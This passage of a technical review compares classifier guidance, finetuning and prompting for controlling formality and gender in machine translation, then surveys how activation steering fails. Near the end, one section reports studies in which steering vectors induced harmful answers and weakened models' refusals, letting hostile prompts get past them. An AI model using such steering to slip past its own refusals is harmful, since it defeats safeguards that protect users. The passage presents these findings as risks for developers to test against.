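Guidance led by an average of 10 points in Portuguese, the closest of the three languages, and 7 in Korean, the most distant, while finetuning led by 5 in Russian. These results don't match Liu and Niehues's statement that the gap between the methods closes especially with distant languages.

Whether the requested text was formal or informal explains the results better than distance does. On formal text, finetuning beat guidance in eight of the nine comparisons and reached at least 98% in Portuguese and Russian. Its failures were in informal text. The original model wrote informal Portuguese 52.3% of the time. Finetuning on informal sentences in other languages lowered this to between 28.7% and 51.0%, while guidance raised it to between 74% and 84%. These numbers favour finetuning for formal Portuguese or Russian, even without labelled sentences in those languages, and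 suggest that guidance is mainly useful for informal text.

The Korean results need the most caution. With training on all five languages, guidance scored 64.4% and finetuning 57.4%, on a scale where 50% means no control. Finetuning raised COMET from the original model's 82.6 to 84.7 but lowered BLEU from 15.7 to 13.4, perhaps partly because the finetuned models so often used the wrong form. Guidance lowered both slightly, to 82.2 and 15.5.

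Liu and Niehues also had 400 labelled Korean sentences for each form, which they held back for a separate test. Finetuning on them gave 86.5%. Training the guidance classifier on them gave 66.5%, hardly better than the 64.4% to 65.8% it reached without any Korean labels. Guidance therefore lost little in transferring to Korean, but mostly because its score was low even with Korean labels.

Liu and Niehues point out that Korean has several levels of formality, so it is unclear how the two levels a controller was trained on map onto them. This may well explain why finetuning on other languages did so badly. It explains the guidance results poorly, because guidance didn't improve even with Korean labels, which establish the mapping. A steering strength tuned for German or Korean word order may contribute, but neither explanation has been tested. Korean puts much of its politeness marking in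 verb endings, which come late in the clause, so for most of a sentence the words written so far give the classifier little evidence of formality.

Guidance did much less well on a second model, an ordinary transformer that Liu and Niehues trained from scratch. Its training data had up to a million sentence pairs per language and covered only the languages in their experiments. On this model, guidance beat finetuning only in the three Korean comparisons. In Portuguese it scored 61% to 68%, against 75% to 89% for finetuning. Its success on NLLB-200 therefore seems to depend on pretraining across many languages. On the smaller model, both methods also worked better when the controller was trained on all five languages rather than one, but on NLLB-200 this made no consistent difference.

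### Grammatical gender and unfamiliar text

An English sentence about an actor may not reveal whether the actor is a man or a woman, but a Spanish translation usually has to. Liu and Niehues used this to test what happens when the labelled sentences differ greatly from the text to be translated. The artificial training sentences averaged 5.5 Spanish words, while the test sentences came from TED talks and averaged about 25. The controllers had no labelled sentences for Italian or French.

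| Target language | Measure | Original model | Guidance | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Feminine accuracy | 58.8% | 75.0% | 90.2% |
| | Masculine accuracy | 86.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| | COMET | 84.9 | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| Italian | Feminine accuracy | 53.8% | 72.3% | 83.6% |
| | Masculine accuracy | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| | COMET | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| French | Feminine accuracy | 55.3% | 67.8% | 78.9% |
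| | Masculine accuracy | 88.4% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| | COMET | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The original model defaulted strongly to the masculine, and finetuning corrected this far better than guidance did, with feminine accuracy 11 to 15 points higher. But finetuning also lowered COMET significantly in all three languages, by 0.9 in Spanish and 0.6 in the other two. Guidance lowered it by 0.1 to 0.4, and none of these drops was significant.

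Liu and Niehues take this as a sign that guidance is more robust to a mismatch between training and test text. The result is evidence for that, but the advantage is small. They compared each method only with the original model, and in Italian the two methods differ by just 0.2 COMET. Most people who need the right gender would probably accept a loss of that size for 11 more points of feminine accuracy.

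They attribute it to the last decoder layer's emphasis on words over subject matter. A simpler explanation is that finetuning trains the model to write short, artificial sentences, whereas guidance doesn't train the model at all. Steering strength also matters, since the step size for gender was half that for formality. Smaller steps would be expected to preserve quality and give weaker control, as happened here. A fairer test would vary the steering strength and the number of finetuning updates, and compare the quality of the two methods at equal accuracy.

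The quality advantage also disappeared in a test between Spanish, French and Italian, where the source sentence already shows the gender. Both methods significantly lowered COMET, by 0.4, when translating from Spanish into Italian, and neither had a significant effect on it in the other three language pairs. Even with the gender in the source, the original model got only 75–83% of the feminine forms right. Guidance raised that to 85–88% and finetuning to 89–91%.

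### New source languages

Changing the source language hurts finetuning much less than changing the target language. CoCoA-MT translates many of its English sentences into several languages, so Liu and Niehues could pair, say, a French translation with a German one and test French to German. The controllers were trained on labelled examples in the target language, but only with English as the source.

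Finetuning beat guidance in all ten comparisons, which covered five target languages with formal and informal source sentences. Finetuning averaged 88.5% to 100%, compared with 54.5% to 90.9% for guidance. Formality depends mostly on which words appear in the output, so a controller that has learned to write formal German can do so whatever it is translating from.

Without a controller, NLLB-200 only weakly carries the source's formality into its translations. Its Spanish translations were formal 57.8% of the time when the source was formal and 20.3% when it was informal. In Hindi, about 98% of the output was formal in both cases. The controllers could also override the source's formality. Guidance produced formal German from informal sources 94.0% of the time and informal German from formal sources 71.5% of the time.

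### Guidance on top of finetuning

Liu and Niehues got their best zero-shot results by applying guidance to models they had already finetuned. These are the average formality accuracies on NLLB-200 with controllers trained on all five languages:

| New target language | Guidance | Finetuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 82.4% | 75.3% | 91.6% |
| Russian | 82.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| Korean | 64.4% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

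Most of the improvement in Portuguese came from the informal form, which rose from 51.0% with finetuning alone to 83.2% with guidance added. Guidance multiplied the odds of informal Portuguese by about four on the original model and about five on the finetuned one, so it seems to work equally well on both. COMET scores stayed within half a point of those of the finetuned models.

For gender, the combination raised feminine accuracy from 83.6% to 88.6% in Italian and from 78.9% to 87.0% in French. In Italian, COMET fell to 82.6, 1.5 below the original model's score. Liu and Niehues attribute this to the steering strength, which they had chosen for guidance alone and didn't have time to tune again.

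Combining the two methods also means storing a full model for each form and generating text slowly. In the hardest case, Korean, finetuning on 400 labelled sentences per form beat the combination by almost 20 points.

### The Bengali test

Bengali is the only language in the study that NLLB-200's developers class as low-resource, meaning little training text exists for it. Liu and Niehues translated 16 English sentences into Bengali five ways, using the original model, formal and informal guidance, and formal and informal finetuning. One native speaker rated all 80 translations for quality, from 1 to 5, and for formality, from 1 (very informal) to 3 (formal).

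The test is too small to show which method is better. When the target was formal, guided translations were more formal than the original in nine of 16 cases (56.3%) and finetuned ones in seven (43.8%). When the target was informal, each method produced a more informal translation than the original in ten of 16 cases. Quality ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.44 across the steered systems, with standard deviations of 0.7 or more.

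The published figures also contradict each other. Formal guidance had nine wins, four ties and three losses against the original model. On a three-point scale, the wins would add at least nine points in total and the losses would subtract at most six, so the average should have risen by at least 0.19, but the reported average fell from 2.69 to 2.63. The wins for informal translation don't fit the averages either. Until someone resolves this, the Bengali results show at most that the outputs remained usable, with some sign of a shift towards the informal form.

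### How well the recommendations hold up

Liu and Niehues advise developers to finetune if they have even a few hundred labelled sentences of the right kind. Their results strongly support this, especially for a form that the original model avoids.

They consider guidance more promising for distant new target languages and for strong mismatches between training and test text. The evidence for this is much weaker. Korean is the only distant language in the automatic tests, and guidance gave weak control there. Commissioning 400 Korean sentences in both forms and finetuning on them would have gained 22 points. In the mismatch experiments, finetuning still gave better control, though it reduced quality modestly. The requested form also matters, because guidance's zero-shot wins came almost entirely from informal text.

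They also recommend guidance when a developer can't finetune a model or can't host several versions of it. The second reason is weaker now, because a single finetuned model can handle both forms.

### Formality control since 2023

Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization*, finetuned the same 600-million-parameter NLLB model on CoCoA-MT, but put a tag for the wanted form in front of each source sentence. Liu and Niehues had tried such tags and found them too weak. Here, one model per language pair handled both forms and reached a matched accuracy of 96.6%. Longer training may explain the better result, since they trained for up to 30 passes through the data, stopping earlier if the model no longer improved on a validation set.

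They then trained the model further on pairs of translations, which CoCoA-MT provides, using a method that raises the probability of the right form relative to the wrong one. Accuracy rose to 99.2%, but COMET fell from 83.8 to 83.4. The two translations in a pair differ in form but hardly in quality, so comparing them doesn't teach the model about quality. When they used better translations from a larger model as the preferred examples, accuracy was 97.9% and COMET was 83.9.

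Large language models can do the task from instructions alone. In the same tests, Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, scored 84.3% with an instruction and no examples, 96.3% with two examples and 98.7% with 16. Its COMET scores, between 85.2 and 86.4, were higher than those of the finetuned NLLB models. In 2023, Liu and Niehues justified working on a dedicated translation model partly on the grounds that open language models translated less well. That justification is now much weaker, at least for the languages in CoCoA-MT.

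Merx and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B averaged 95.0% over eight languages when the prompt named the form, and 93.1% when it described the situation without mentioning formality. Such descriptions can fail to produce the intended form. Their original prompt for formal chat described two strangers on a public discussion forum, and Gemma responded with formal German only 7.4% of the time and formal Hindi 89.8% of the time, in line with how people in each language address strangers online. They replaced the forum with a professional conference after seeing this, so the 93.1% is a slight overestimate.

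Guidance averaged 65.0% for Hindi and 59.1% for Italian, while prompting Gemma-3-27B with the descriptions gave 92.9% and 95.4%. Gemma-3-27B has 45 times as many parameters as the NLLB model, so this doesn't compare prompting and guidance on equal terms. But prompting is now an easier option for someone who only needs formal Italian.

These high scores cover only the translations that the program can classify. In tests by Merx and colleagues, it could classify 81% of the Dutch translations but only 39% of the Japanese ones. When Jauregi Unanue and colleagues counted unclassified translations as failures, their best NLLB model and Claude 3 Sonnet with 16 examples both dropped to 70.3%. The marked phrases probably miss many correct alternatives, since such different systems are unlikely to fail on the same share of sentences by coincidence. The 64% recognition rate in the original check also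 suggests this. CoCoA-MT expresses formality mostly through pronouns, so success on it doesn't guarantee appropriate vocabulary.

Prompting is less reliable for gender. Merx and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B sentences whose gender was clear only from the preceding sentence. Under a strict count, the model got 47.0% right with no context, 67.5% with the preceding sentence, and 72.9% with an explicit instruction.

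#### Losing control through finetuning

Finetuning a language model to translate better can nearly eliminate its ability to follow instructions about formality. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a million Spanish–English examples. Before finetuning, prompting the model gave 86.6% formality accuracy in Spanish and 94.0% in German. Finetuning lowered these scores to 56.1% and 58.8%, close to no control, although COMET, a measure of translation quality, rose from 86.0 to 87.0 for Spanish. Finetuning with LoRA gave only slightly better formality accuracy, at 59.1% and 63.1%.

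Mixing 800 formality examples and 800 general instructions into the million translations restored control, with accuracy of 95.5% in Spanish and 93.4% in German, but only when the training examples used the same prompt wording as the test. With different wording, accuracy was 53.8% and 57.7%, apparently because the model had learned to respond to one particular phrase. A model finetuned this way therefore needs testing with instructions it didn't see in training.

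Liu and Niehues saw no comparable damage to translation quality in languages left out of their finetuning, and they attribute this to the small number of updates. The amount of training seems to matter. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* reports that formality control declined steadily as the finetuning data grew to 1.4 million sentence pairs, even though general translation quality improved.

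#### Languages and models that remain difficult

Labelled data are now less scarce for European languages. CoCoA-MT has since added Dutch and Portuguese, the second of which was one of Liu and Niehues's unlabelled languages. *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024) added 11.2 million translations with automatic formality labels. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues used a language model to rewrite some of them with the opposite formality, which gave about 140,000 contrasting examples for each of seven language pairs.

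Automatic labels had already proved useful for languages without human labels. Liu and Niehues list a 2023 system that reached 100% on both formal and informal translation into Portuguese and Russian, using an existing formality classifier that covered those languages. Their own best results, from combining guidance and finetuning, were 83% for informal Portuguese and 93% for informal Russian. Where such a classifier exists, using it to create training data seems better than relying on zero-shot transfer.

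The evidence is thinner for Korean and for low-resource languages. Neither Merx and colleagues nor Jauregi Unanue and colleagues measured formality accuracy in Korean. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes Korean in its test of 15 models on translation instructions, but its overall scores combine style with requirements such as glossaries and file formats. In those tests, following instructions depends heavily on model size. Between the 0.8-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, scores for single instructions doubled from 41% to 82%, while translation quality rose only from 70 to 83.

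Small models can also fail when a prompt contains too many instructions. In Javanese, adding an instruction about audience and tone to the prompt raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's rate of complete failures, mostly output in the wrong language, from 7.0% to 45.5%. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions failed less than 0.6% of the time. Merx and colleagues reduced the small model's rate to 4.0% by using LoRA to finetune it on translations from the largest version. Steering therefore has the most room to help with small models in low-resource languages, though Liu and Niehues's 16 Bengali sentences are too few to show that it does.

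Newer steering experiments support the idea that formality transfers between languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered a language model's formality in languages that were not used to find the steering features, including Amharic and Georgian. About 90% of the outputs stayed in the intended language, and most of the others switched to English, particularly under strong steering towards informality. A developer who steers a general language model this way has to check the output's language as well as its formality.

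Research on steering translation has turned to styles that are hard to describe in an instruction. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the personal style of individual literary translators from 20 examples each. Without examples, three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters matched the intended translator's style in only 8% to 10% of cases, according to a trained classifier. Putting the 20 examples in the prompt raised this to between 24% and 32%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder matched the target style more closely overall than the other methods, without lowering translation quality, and needed less computation than prompting with the examples.

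## How steering fails and how to recognise it

Steering can fail in several ways, and a success rate doesn't show which one occurred. If the edits are too strong, the text becomes repetitive. A classifier can give a high score to activations that don't lead to the wanted text, or it can detect something nobody intended, such as a dialect, which steering then suppresses. Settings that work for one prompt can have no effect on another, and an edit can change behaviour unrelated to the attribute. Of these failures, only repetition is obvious from reading a few outputs.

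### Repetition at high strength

Dathathri and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the words "The potato" with the science word list at nine step sizes, keeping all other settings the same:

| Step size | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | Encyclopedia-style text about the plant and its uses |
| 0.005 | The history of the crop and its value as food |
| 0.01 | University research into the potato's effects on health |
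| 0.02 | A study of the gene behind its taste |
| 0.03 | Research into how potatoes affect the body's chemistry |
| 0.04 | Electrons and chemical bonds in potatoes |
| 0.05 | One ordinary sentence, then "experiment" over and over |
| 0.1 | "experiment" over and over from the eighth word |

The texts are fluent up to a strength of 0.04, but they aren't accurate. At 0.04, GPT-2 wrote that the potato has "a structure called an electron spin resonance", which is really a laboratory technique. GPT-2 also made mistakes at very low strength, such as putting the potato in the carrot family. So steering didn't cause all the mistakes, but steering towards science makes them sound like research.

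There is only one text per step size, so 0.05 is a rough guide to where the collapse begins. Two other potato texts collapsed at 0.03, one into "experiment" and the other into "science".

Both words are on the science list. Each edit raises the probability of the listed words, however often the text has already used them, and language models tend to continue a repetition once it has begun. PPLM's KL penalty and fusion probably can't stop the repetition at that point. They compare the edited probabilities with the original model's, and after ten repetitions of "experiment" the original model also gives a high probability to another.

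Dathathri and colleagues found much less repetition when they stopped the edits after 20 tokens. One of the texts at 0.03 had collapsed just after the words "A potato chip experiment, or". With early stopping, the text was the same up to that point and then described the experiment in ordinary sentences. The paper shows two such examples but gives no collapse rates, so it is unclear how reliably early stopping works. It suits steering towards a topic, because a text that starts out about science tends to stay on science. It would often change nothing in sentence-by-sentence translation, since many sentences are shorter than 20 tokens.

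A gentler option is to reduce the strength with each token. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites a study by Scalena and colleagues in which this improved control without lowering quality. Oozeer and colleagues found that steering improved smoothly as they added small gradient steps, but that several large steps could spoil the text.

A full collapse can be detected from the share of distinct words, but not from perplexity. Milder overuse of topic words is harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues steered a text beginning "The pizza" towards outer space, and the result described a restaurant with "seating space" and "an outdoor space space". The text scores well on the topic's word list but isn't about outer space.

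### High scores without the wanted text

Trained classifiers can fail in the same way, and the cause is harder to see because it lies in the activations. A classifier learns only from activations that ordinary text produces. Suppose a hidden state has three entries, and the third is always zero for ordinary text. A formality classifier with the score

0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂ + 2h₃

is then exactly as accurate as one without the last term. The number 2 might be left over from the random weights the classifier started with, and nothing in the training data would correct it. But the gradient is (0.6, −0.8, 2), so a step along it gets 80% of its gain in score from the third entry, which has nothing to do with formality. A real hidden state has a thousand entries or more, which leaves room for many such directions.

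Attacks on image classifiers exploit the same weakness. They adjust pixels along a gradient until the label changes, while the picture still looks the same to a person. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) describes a version for text. A program turns a text into a vector, moves the vector along a classifier's gradient and turns the result back into text. The attack succeeds if the classifier's answer changes but the text's meaning doesn't. Classifier guidance takes very similar steps, but that result means the steering has failed.

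*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce. A model with a limited context has a finite number of possible prompts, so the hidden states they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of giving exactly another. Even a vector chosen to match one of these points at one token fails to match one at the next.

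The theorem concerns exact matches, so even a state a billionth of a unit from a natural one counts as unnatural. It therefore doesn't show that a classifier will be wrong about steered states. The experiments by Mishra and colleagues are more informative. They tried to recover a prompt from steered activations in three open models and found no match, with distances well above zero. They studied fixed vectors, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect gradient edits to differ.

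An unnatural activation may also have no effect on the text. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins and that later layers pull a disturbed activation back into one of them. If so, an edit could raise the classifier's score at one layer without changing the output, unless the edit was large enough to move the activation into a different basin.

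Classifier scores for generated text can be misleading, even when a different classifier computes the edits. Oozeer and colleagues trained their scoring classifier on separate examples, but its scores still often conflicted with a language model judge's verdicts. The judge was given only the cases with the largest differences, so agreement on the rest may well be lower. The researchers suggest that differences of less than ten percentage points in the classifier's probabilities are less visible in the text.

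A classifier that reads finished text can also be wrong. In Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment test, such a classifier labelled 96.6% of the texts from CTRL, the model trained with control codes, with the intended sentiment, while human annotators did so for 76.7%. The annotators could answer "neither", but a classifier that has to choose between positive and negative will match the intended sentiment about half the time on text with no clear sentiment.

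The classifier that computes the edits therefore shouldn't be the only judge of the result. A quick check is to run the finished text through the unedited model and score it again with the same classifier. If the score is much lower than it was during generation, the edits changed the activations more than the words. This check matters more for Liu and Niehues's translation version, which scores only the words already written, than for PPLM, whose soft next token makes the score depend on the choice of the next word. The check can't detect text that the classifier wrongly scores highly, so a developer also needs a judge trained on different data and people who read a sample of the outputs.

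Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on the activations that fooled it. *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that a classifier trained once on a limited set of activations could be an unreliable guide for editing a model. Its method alternates between changing the model to satisfy the classifier and retraining the classifier on the changed model's activations. The model isn't frozen, because the method edits it with LoRA, but a developer could do something similar with guidance by labelling steered outputs and adding their activations to the classifier's training data.

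#### Limiting how far the edits go

Gradient steering can keep its text coherent if something limits the edits. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a vector u to the last hidden state before each word and penalise its effect on the word probabilities. For small edits, the KL divergence between the edited and original probabilities is approximately

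½ uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here p is the vector of original probabilities, diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities, and W is the matrix that converts hidden states into word scores. The formula equals half the variance of the changes in the word scores, with each word weighted by its original probability.

Suppose the only words are "Sie" at 62% and "du" at 38%. An edit that adds 0.5 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its penalty is zero. An edit that adds 0.5 to the score for "Sie" and subtracts 0.5 from that for "du" raises "Sie" to 82%, and its penalty is 0.12. If each score is one entry of the hidden state, both edits have the same length, so a penalty on length alone would be the same for both.

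Entesari and colleagues tested the method on human preferences and code generation, with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. The method achieved the highest reward in six of seven settings, and its texts were about as coherent and varied as those from reranking. Because the method maximises the reward, coherence and variety are more independent evidence than the reward itself.

Their program scores finished texts and estimates the gradient from those scores, so unnatural activations can't raise the reward unless they change the text. The result supports limiting the edits, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained on activations is safe to follow. A KL limit restricts how much the text changes, but within it the edits can still push towards whatever the classifier has mistaken for the attribute.

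### Suppressing a dialect or a group

Toxicity classifiers often make such a mistake. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) tested PPLM and three other methods on GPT-2 medium, using non-toxic tweets. Steering away from toxicity multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in "White-Aligned English" and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose disproportionately on tweets in African-American English. Part of the overall rise probably came from training the classifier on website comments and testing on tweets, but that doesn't explain why the rise differed so much between groups.

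Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between African-American English and White-Aligned English. The detoxification method, GeDi, adjusts GPT-2's word probabilities using a second, smaller language model. Without GeDi, perplexity was already about three times as high for African-American English. At the highest strength tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

Xu and colleagues also gave each model the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of unmodified GPT-2. Crowdworkers rated the continuations of tweets in African-American English worse on topic, fluency and style, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Speakers of the dialect might have to switch to another form of English to get a useful answer.

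The problem comes from the labels. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear more often in toxic examples. A classifier learns both patterns, so its gradient points away from the dialect and the group names as well as from abuse.

One of the four methods was GPT-2 finetuned on the non-toxic comments, and it had the same problem, with perplexity rising more on African-American English and identity terms. The crowdworkers rated every method except finetuning as less fluent than the original. Xu and colleagues expect the same problem with other attributes, including sentiment, because sentiment data also contain racial bias.

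Welbl and colleagues found a similar harm in models trained from scratch on filtered text, but they didn't measure it for PPLM or finetuned models. Their unfiltered model predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 (lower is better). Filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, it raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African-American English than on White-Aligned English, 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened that gap.

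The automatic toxicity scores had the same bias. Perspective API scored some texts from the most strictly filtered model above 0.5, and 30.2% of those texts contained the word "gay". When the researchers used tweets as prompts, the API scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-Aligned English. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both dialects, with averages of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who relied on the API might have increased the steering strength unnecessarily.

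Loss and perplexity can fail to show that a group has almost disappeared from a model's output. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by no more than −ln(ε)/n, where n is the number of tokens. For example, a filter that accepts only one in a hundred texts that mention actresses would remove almost all mentions of them, but for a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token would rise by at most 0.046. They say that similar concerns apply to PPLM and finetuning. A more direct test is to count how often each group appears in the generated text before and after steering.

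Before using the classifier, a developer can also test it on pairs of sentences that have the same meaning but differ in dialect, or that differ only in the group they name. If the scores within a pair differ, the labels or the training data need correcting. Lowering the steering strength reduces the harm but does not remove its cause.

### Different results from the same settings

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three chat models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, using 50 prompts and a wide range of strengths. A language model labelled each of the 1.4 million resulting texts as lacking the concept, answering the prompt coherently with the concept, or incoherent. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

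Only 11% to 23% of the texts succeeded, depending on the model and the method. These rates are low partly because they include texts steered far too weakly or too strongly. As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The best range of strengths varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the edit from no effect to ruining the text, so a single setting for all concepts would have failed on many. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Behaviours such as asking a clarifying question had success rates of 13% to 30%.

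Fan and colleagues used only fixed vectors, but one of their two methods added the weight vector of a linear classifier. The normalised gradient of such a classifier has the same direction, so their findings apply to direct edits with a linear classifier. The findings don't cover nonlinear classifiers or gradients that pass through the model, as PPLM's do.

*IDEEA* (2026) and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) both attribute part of the problem to using the same vector for every input. The second proposes multiplying selected activations by a factor instead of adding a constant, so that the edit scales with the activation. PPLM's edits also depend on the text, but with the same settings it still kept to the topic far more often for politics than for the military.

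An edit can also push an output the wrong way, as formal guidance did for three of the 16 sentences in Liu and Niehues's Bengali test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering vectors varied in effect from input to input, could rely on misleading features and often failed on unfamiliar data. Because an average hides such cases, a developer can compare the steered and unsteered output for each input and count how many moved towards the attribute, how many moved away and how many stayed the same.

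Multiple-choice tests need another check because an edit that makes the model favour the letter A looks successful whenever A is the wanted answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* keeps the edit fixed and changes how the answers are encoded to measure how much of the effect comes from the encoding.

#### Adjusting the strength

The right strength also depends on the model. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured the average length of the hidden states at the layers they steered. It was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.4 in Mistral-7B, 267 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B. An edit of length 5 is about half the length of a typical hidden state in the Llama model and about 1% in the Gemma model. A normalised gradient step also has a fixed length, so a step size that works in one model may be too large or too small in another. Expressing the step size as a fraction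 of the typical hidden state length gives a better starting point, though it still needs tuning.

Fan and colleagues can often predict the outcome of steering before the model has finished writing. They generate the first six tokens with steering, then run the same tokens through the model without it. A set of decision trees uses the differences between the hidden states at several layers to predict whether the edit is too weak, successful or too strong. For concepts absent from the training data, the predictor's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.7. The predictor was most reliable for edits that were too strong.

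A developer can use the predictor to test many steering strengths and generate full texts only for the promising ones. Fan and colleagues found nearly the best strengths this way, using a small fraction of the usual generation compute. A developer can make the same comparison of hidden states with gradient edits, but the predictor would need retraining on examples of those edits.

### Changes outside the attribute

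Steering a model towards a narrow behaviour can change its behaviour much more broadly. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) finetuned the chat model Qwen3.5-27B on insecure computer code. They then measured how the finetuned model's activations differed from the original's on 6,000 programming requests, and added the average difference to the original model's activations. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety tests, while the original gave almost none. Overall, it gave harmful answers more often than the finetuned model, though less often in some categories.

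The rate of harmful answers rose with steering strength, then fell as the text became incoherent. A low rate at high strength can therefore mean that the model no longer produces usable answers, so a safety test also has to measure coherence.

This vector came from deliberately harmful examples, so the result doesn't show that steering for formality would do the same. Two studies that Cao and colleagues cite are more relevant to ordinary uses. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors could make models refuse fewer harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for harmless goals, such as answering in a structured data format, helped hostile prompts get past a model's refusals.

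All of this work used fixed vectors, but if random directions can weaken refusals, a classifier's gradient may too. The risk applies to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, which the original GPT-2 and NLLB-200 were not. Developers can detect it by testing refusals and unrelated skills with and without steering, at the strength they intend to use.

Steering should be tested on tasks that make the model write at length. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token and measured general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, reading the answer from a single pass through the model. Accuracy stayed flat at every strength because each question received only one edit. When they edited every token instead, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They therefore switched to school mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning and the edits can build up over many tokens.

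#### Compressed models

Developers often store a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Bhandari and Wade tested whether this makes steering more harmful to a model's other abilities. They adjusted the steering strength until each version of a model showed the same change in sentiment, then compared the loss of accuracy in mathematics. With 8-bit weights, the difference in this loss from the 16-bit models was only −0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.026 to 0.007. With 4-bit weights, the difference was −0.017, but the interval from −0.067 to 0.033 was too wide to show whether steering became more harmful.

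Compressing a model can damage it more than steering does. Using 4-bit weights cut Mistral-7B's mathematics score from 0.545 to 0.365 before any steering. A developer who compares a steered 4-bit model with an unsteered 16-bit one could wrongly blame the whole loss on steering.

Attempts to steer the length of the model's reasoning failed differently in each direction. Steering towards longer reasoning increased the length gradually until the model no longer stopped by itself. Steering towards shorter reasoning reduced it by only 12% to 30% before the model abruptly began to return empty answers. Bhandari and Wade excluded failed outputs from the length figures and reported their share separately. Otherwise, empty answers would have looked like very successful shortening.

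The steering vectors from 8- and 4-bit models pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the 16-bit originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.945 (1 means the same direction). This suggests that compression might also change a linear classifier's direction very little, but the researchers tested only mean differences, and they didn't test backpropagation through compressed weights, which PPLM would need. They computed each vector from the compressed model's own activations, and it makes sense to train a classifier on those too.

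### Attributes with more than two levels

Liu and Niehues used only two classes, formal and informal, for both Bengali and Korean, so their results don't show whether guidance can reach the levels in between. German has two forms of address, but Bengali has three words for "you", each with its own verb forms. *Tui* is for intimates and small children, *tumi* for friends and family, and *apni* for strangers and elders. In Korean, "Are you going?" can be *ga?*, *gayo?* or *gamnikka?*, from casual to formal. Korean also separately marks respect for the subject of the sentence, as in *gaseyo?*

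Reducing the strength of a two-class controller isn't a reliable way to reach a middle level of politeness. Suppose an edit at half strength makes *tui* and *apni* equally likely. The model then writes each about equally often, and it writes the middle form, *tumi*, only if that was already likely. Typical signs are a polite pronoun with a familiar verb, or politeness that changes from one sentence to the next. A test that recognises only "formal" and "informal" may miss both.

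A classifier with one class per level is more promising. Oozeer and colleagues trained one classifier for six conversational tones and another for ten debating styles, and their program can steer towards some classes and away from others at once. A Bengali version could steer towards *tumi* and away from both *tui* and *apni*. It would need labelled sentences for all three levels. Success with tones is only indirect evidence that the method would work for politeness.

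Attributes such as anger or simplicity vary continuously, so steering them requires a score instead of classes. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) trains a small network to predict a response's quality score from the last layer's hidden states, and edits those states along the network's gradient. Following that gradient always pushes the score up. To stop at a chosen level t, a developer could instead minimise (f(h) − t)², where f(h) is the predicted score.

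A fixed vector can miss the middle of a scale even when its strength is right. Suppose casual text has a hidden state of (0, 0), polite text (1, 1) and very formal text (2, 0). Moving halfway from casual to very formal leads to (1, 0), which is as far from polite text as from either extreme. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the levels of many concepts don't lie on a straight line in text-to-image models. Its method fits a curve through the levels and moves the activations along it. A nonlinear classifier's gradient can also change direction along the way, but whether politeness levels lie on a curve in language models hasn't been tested yet.

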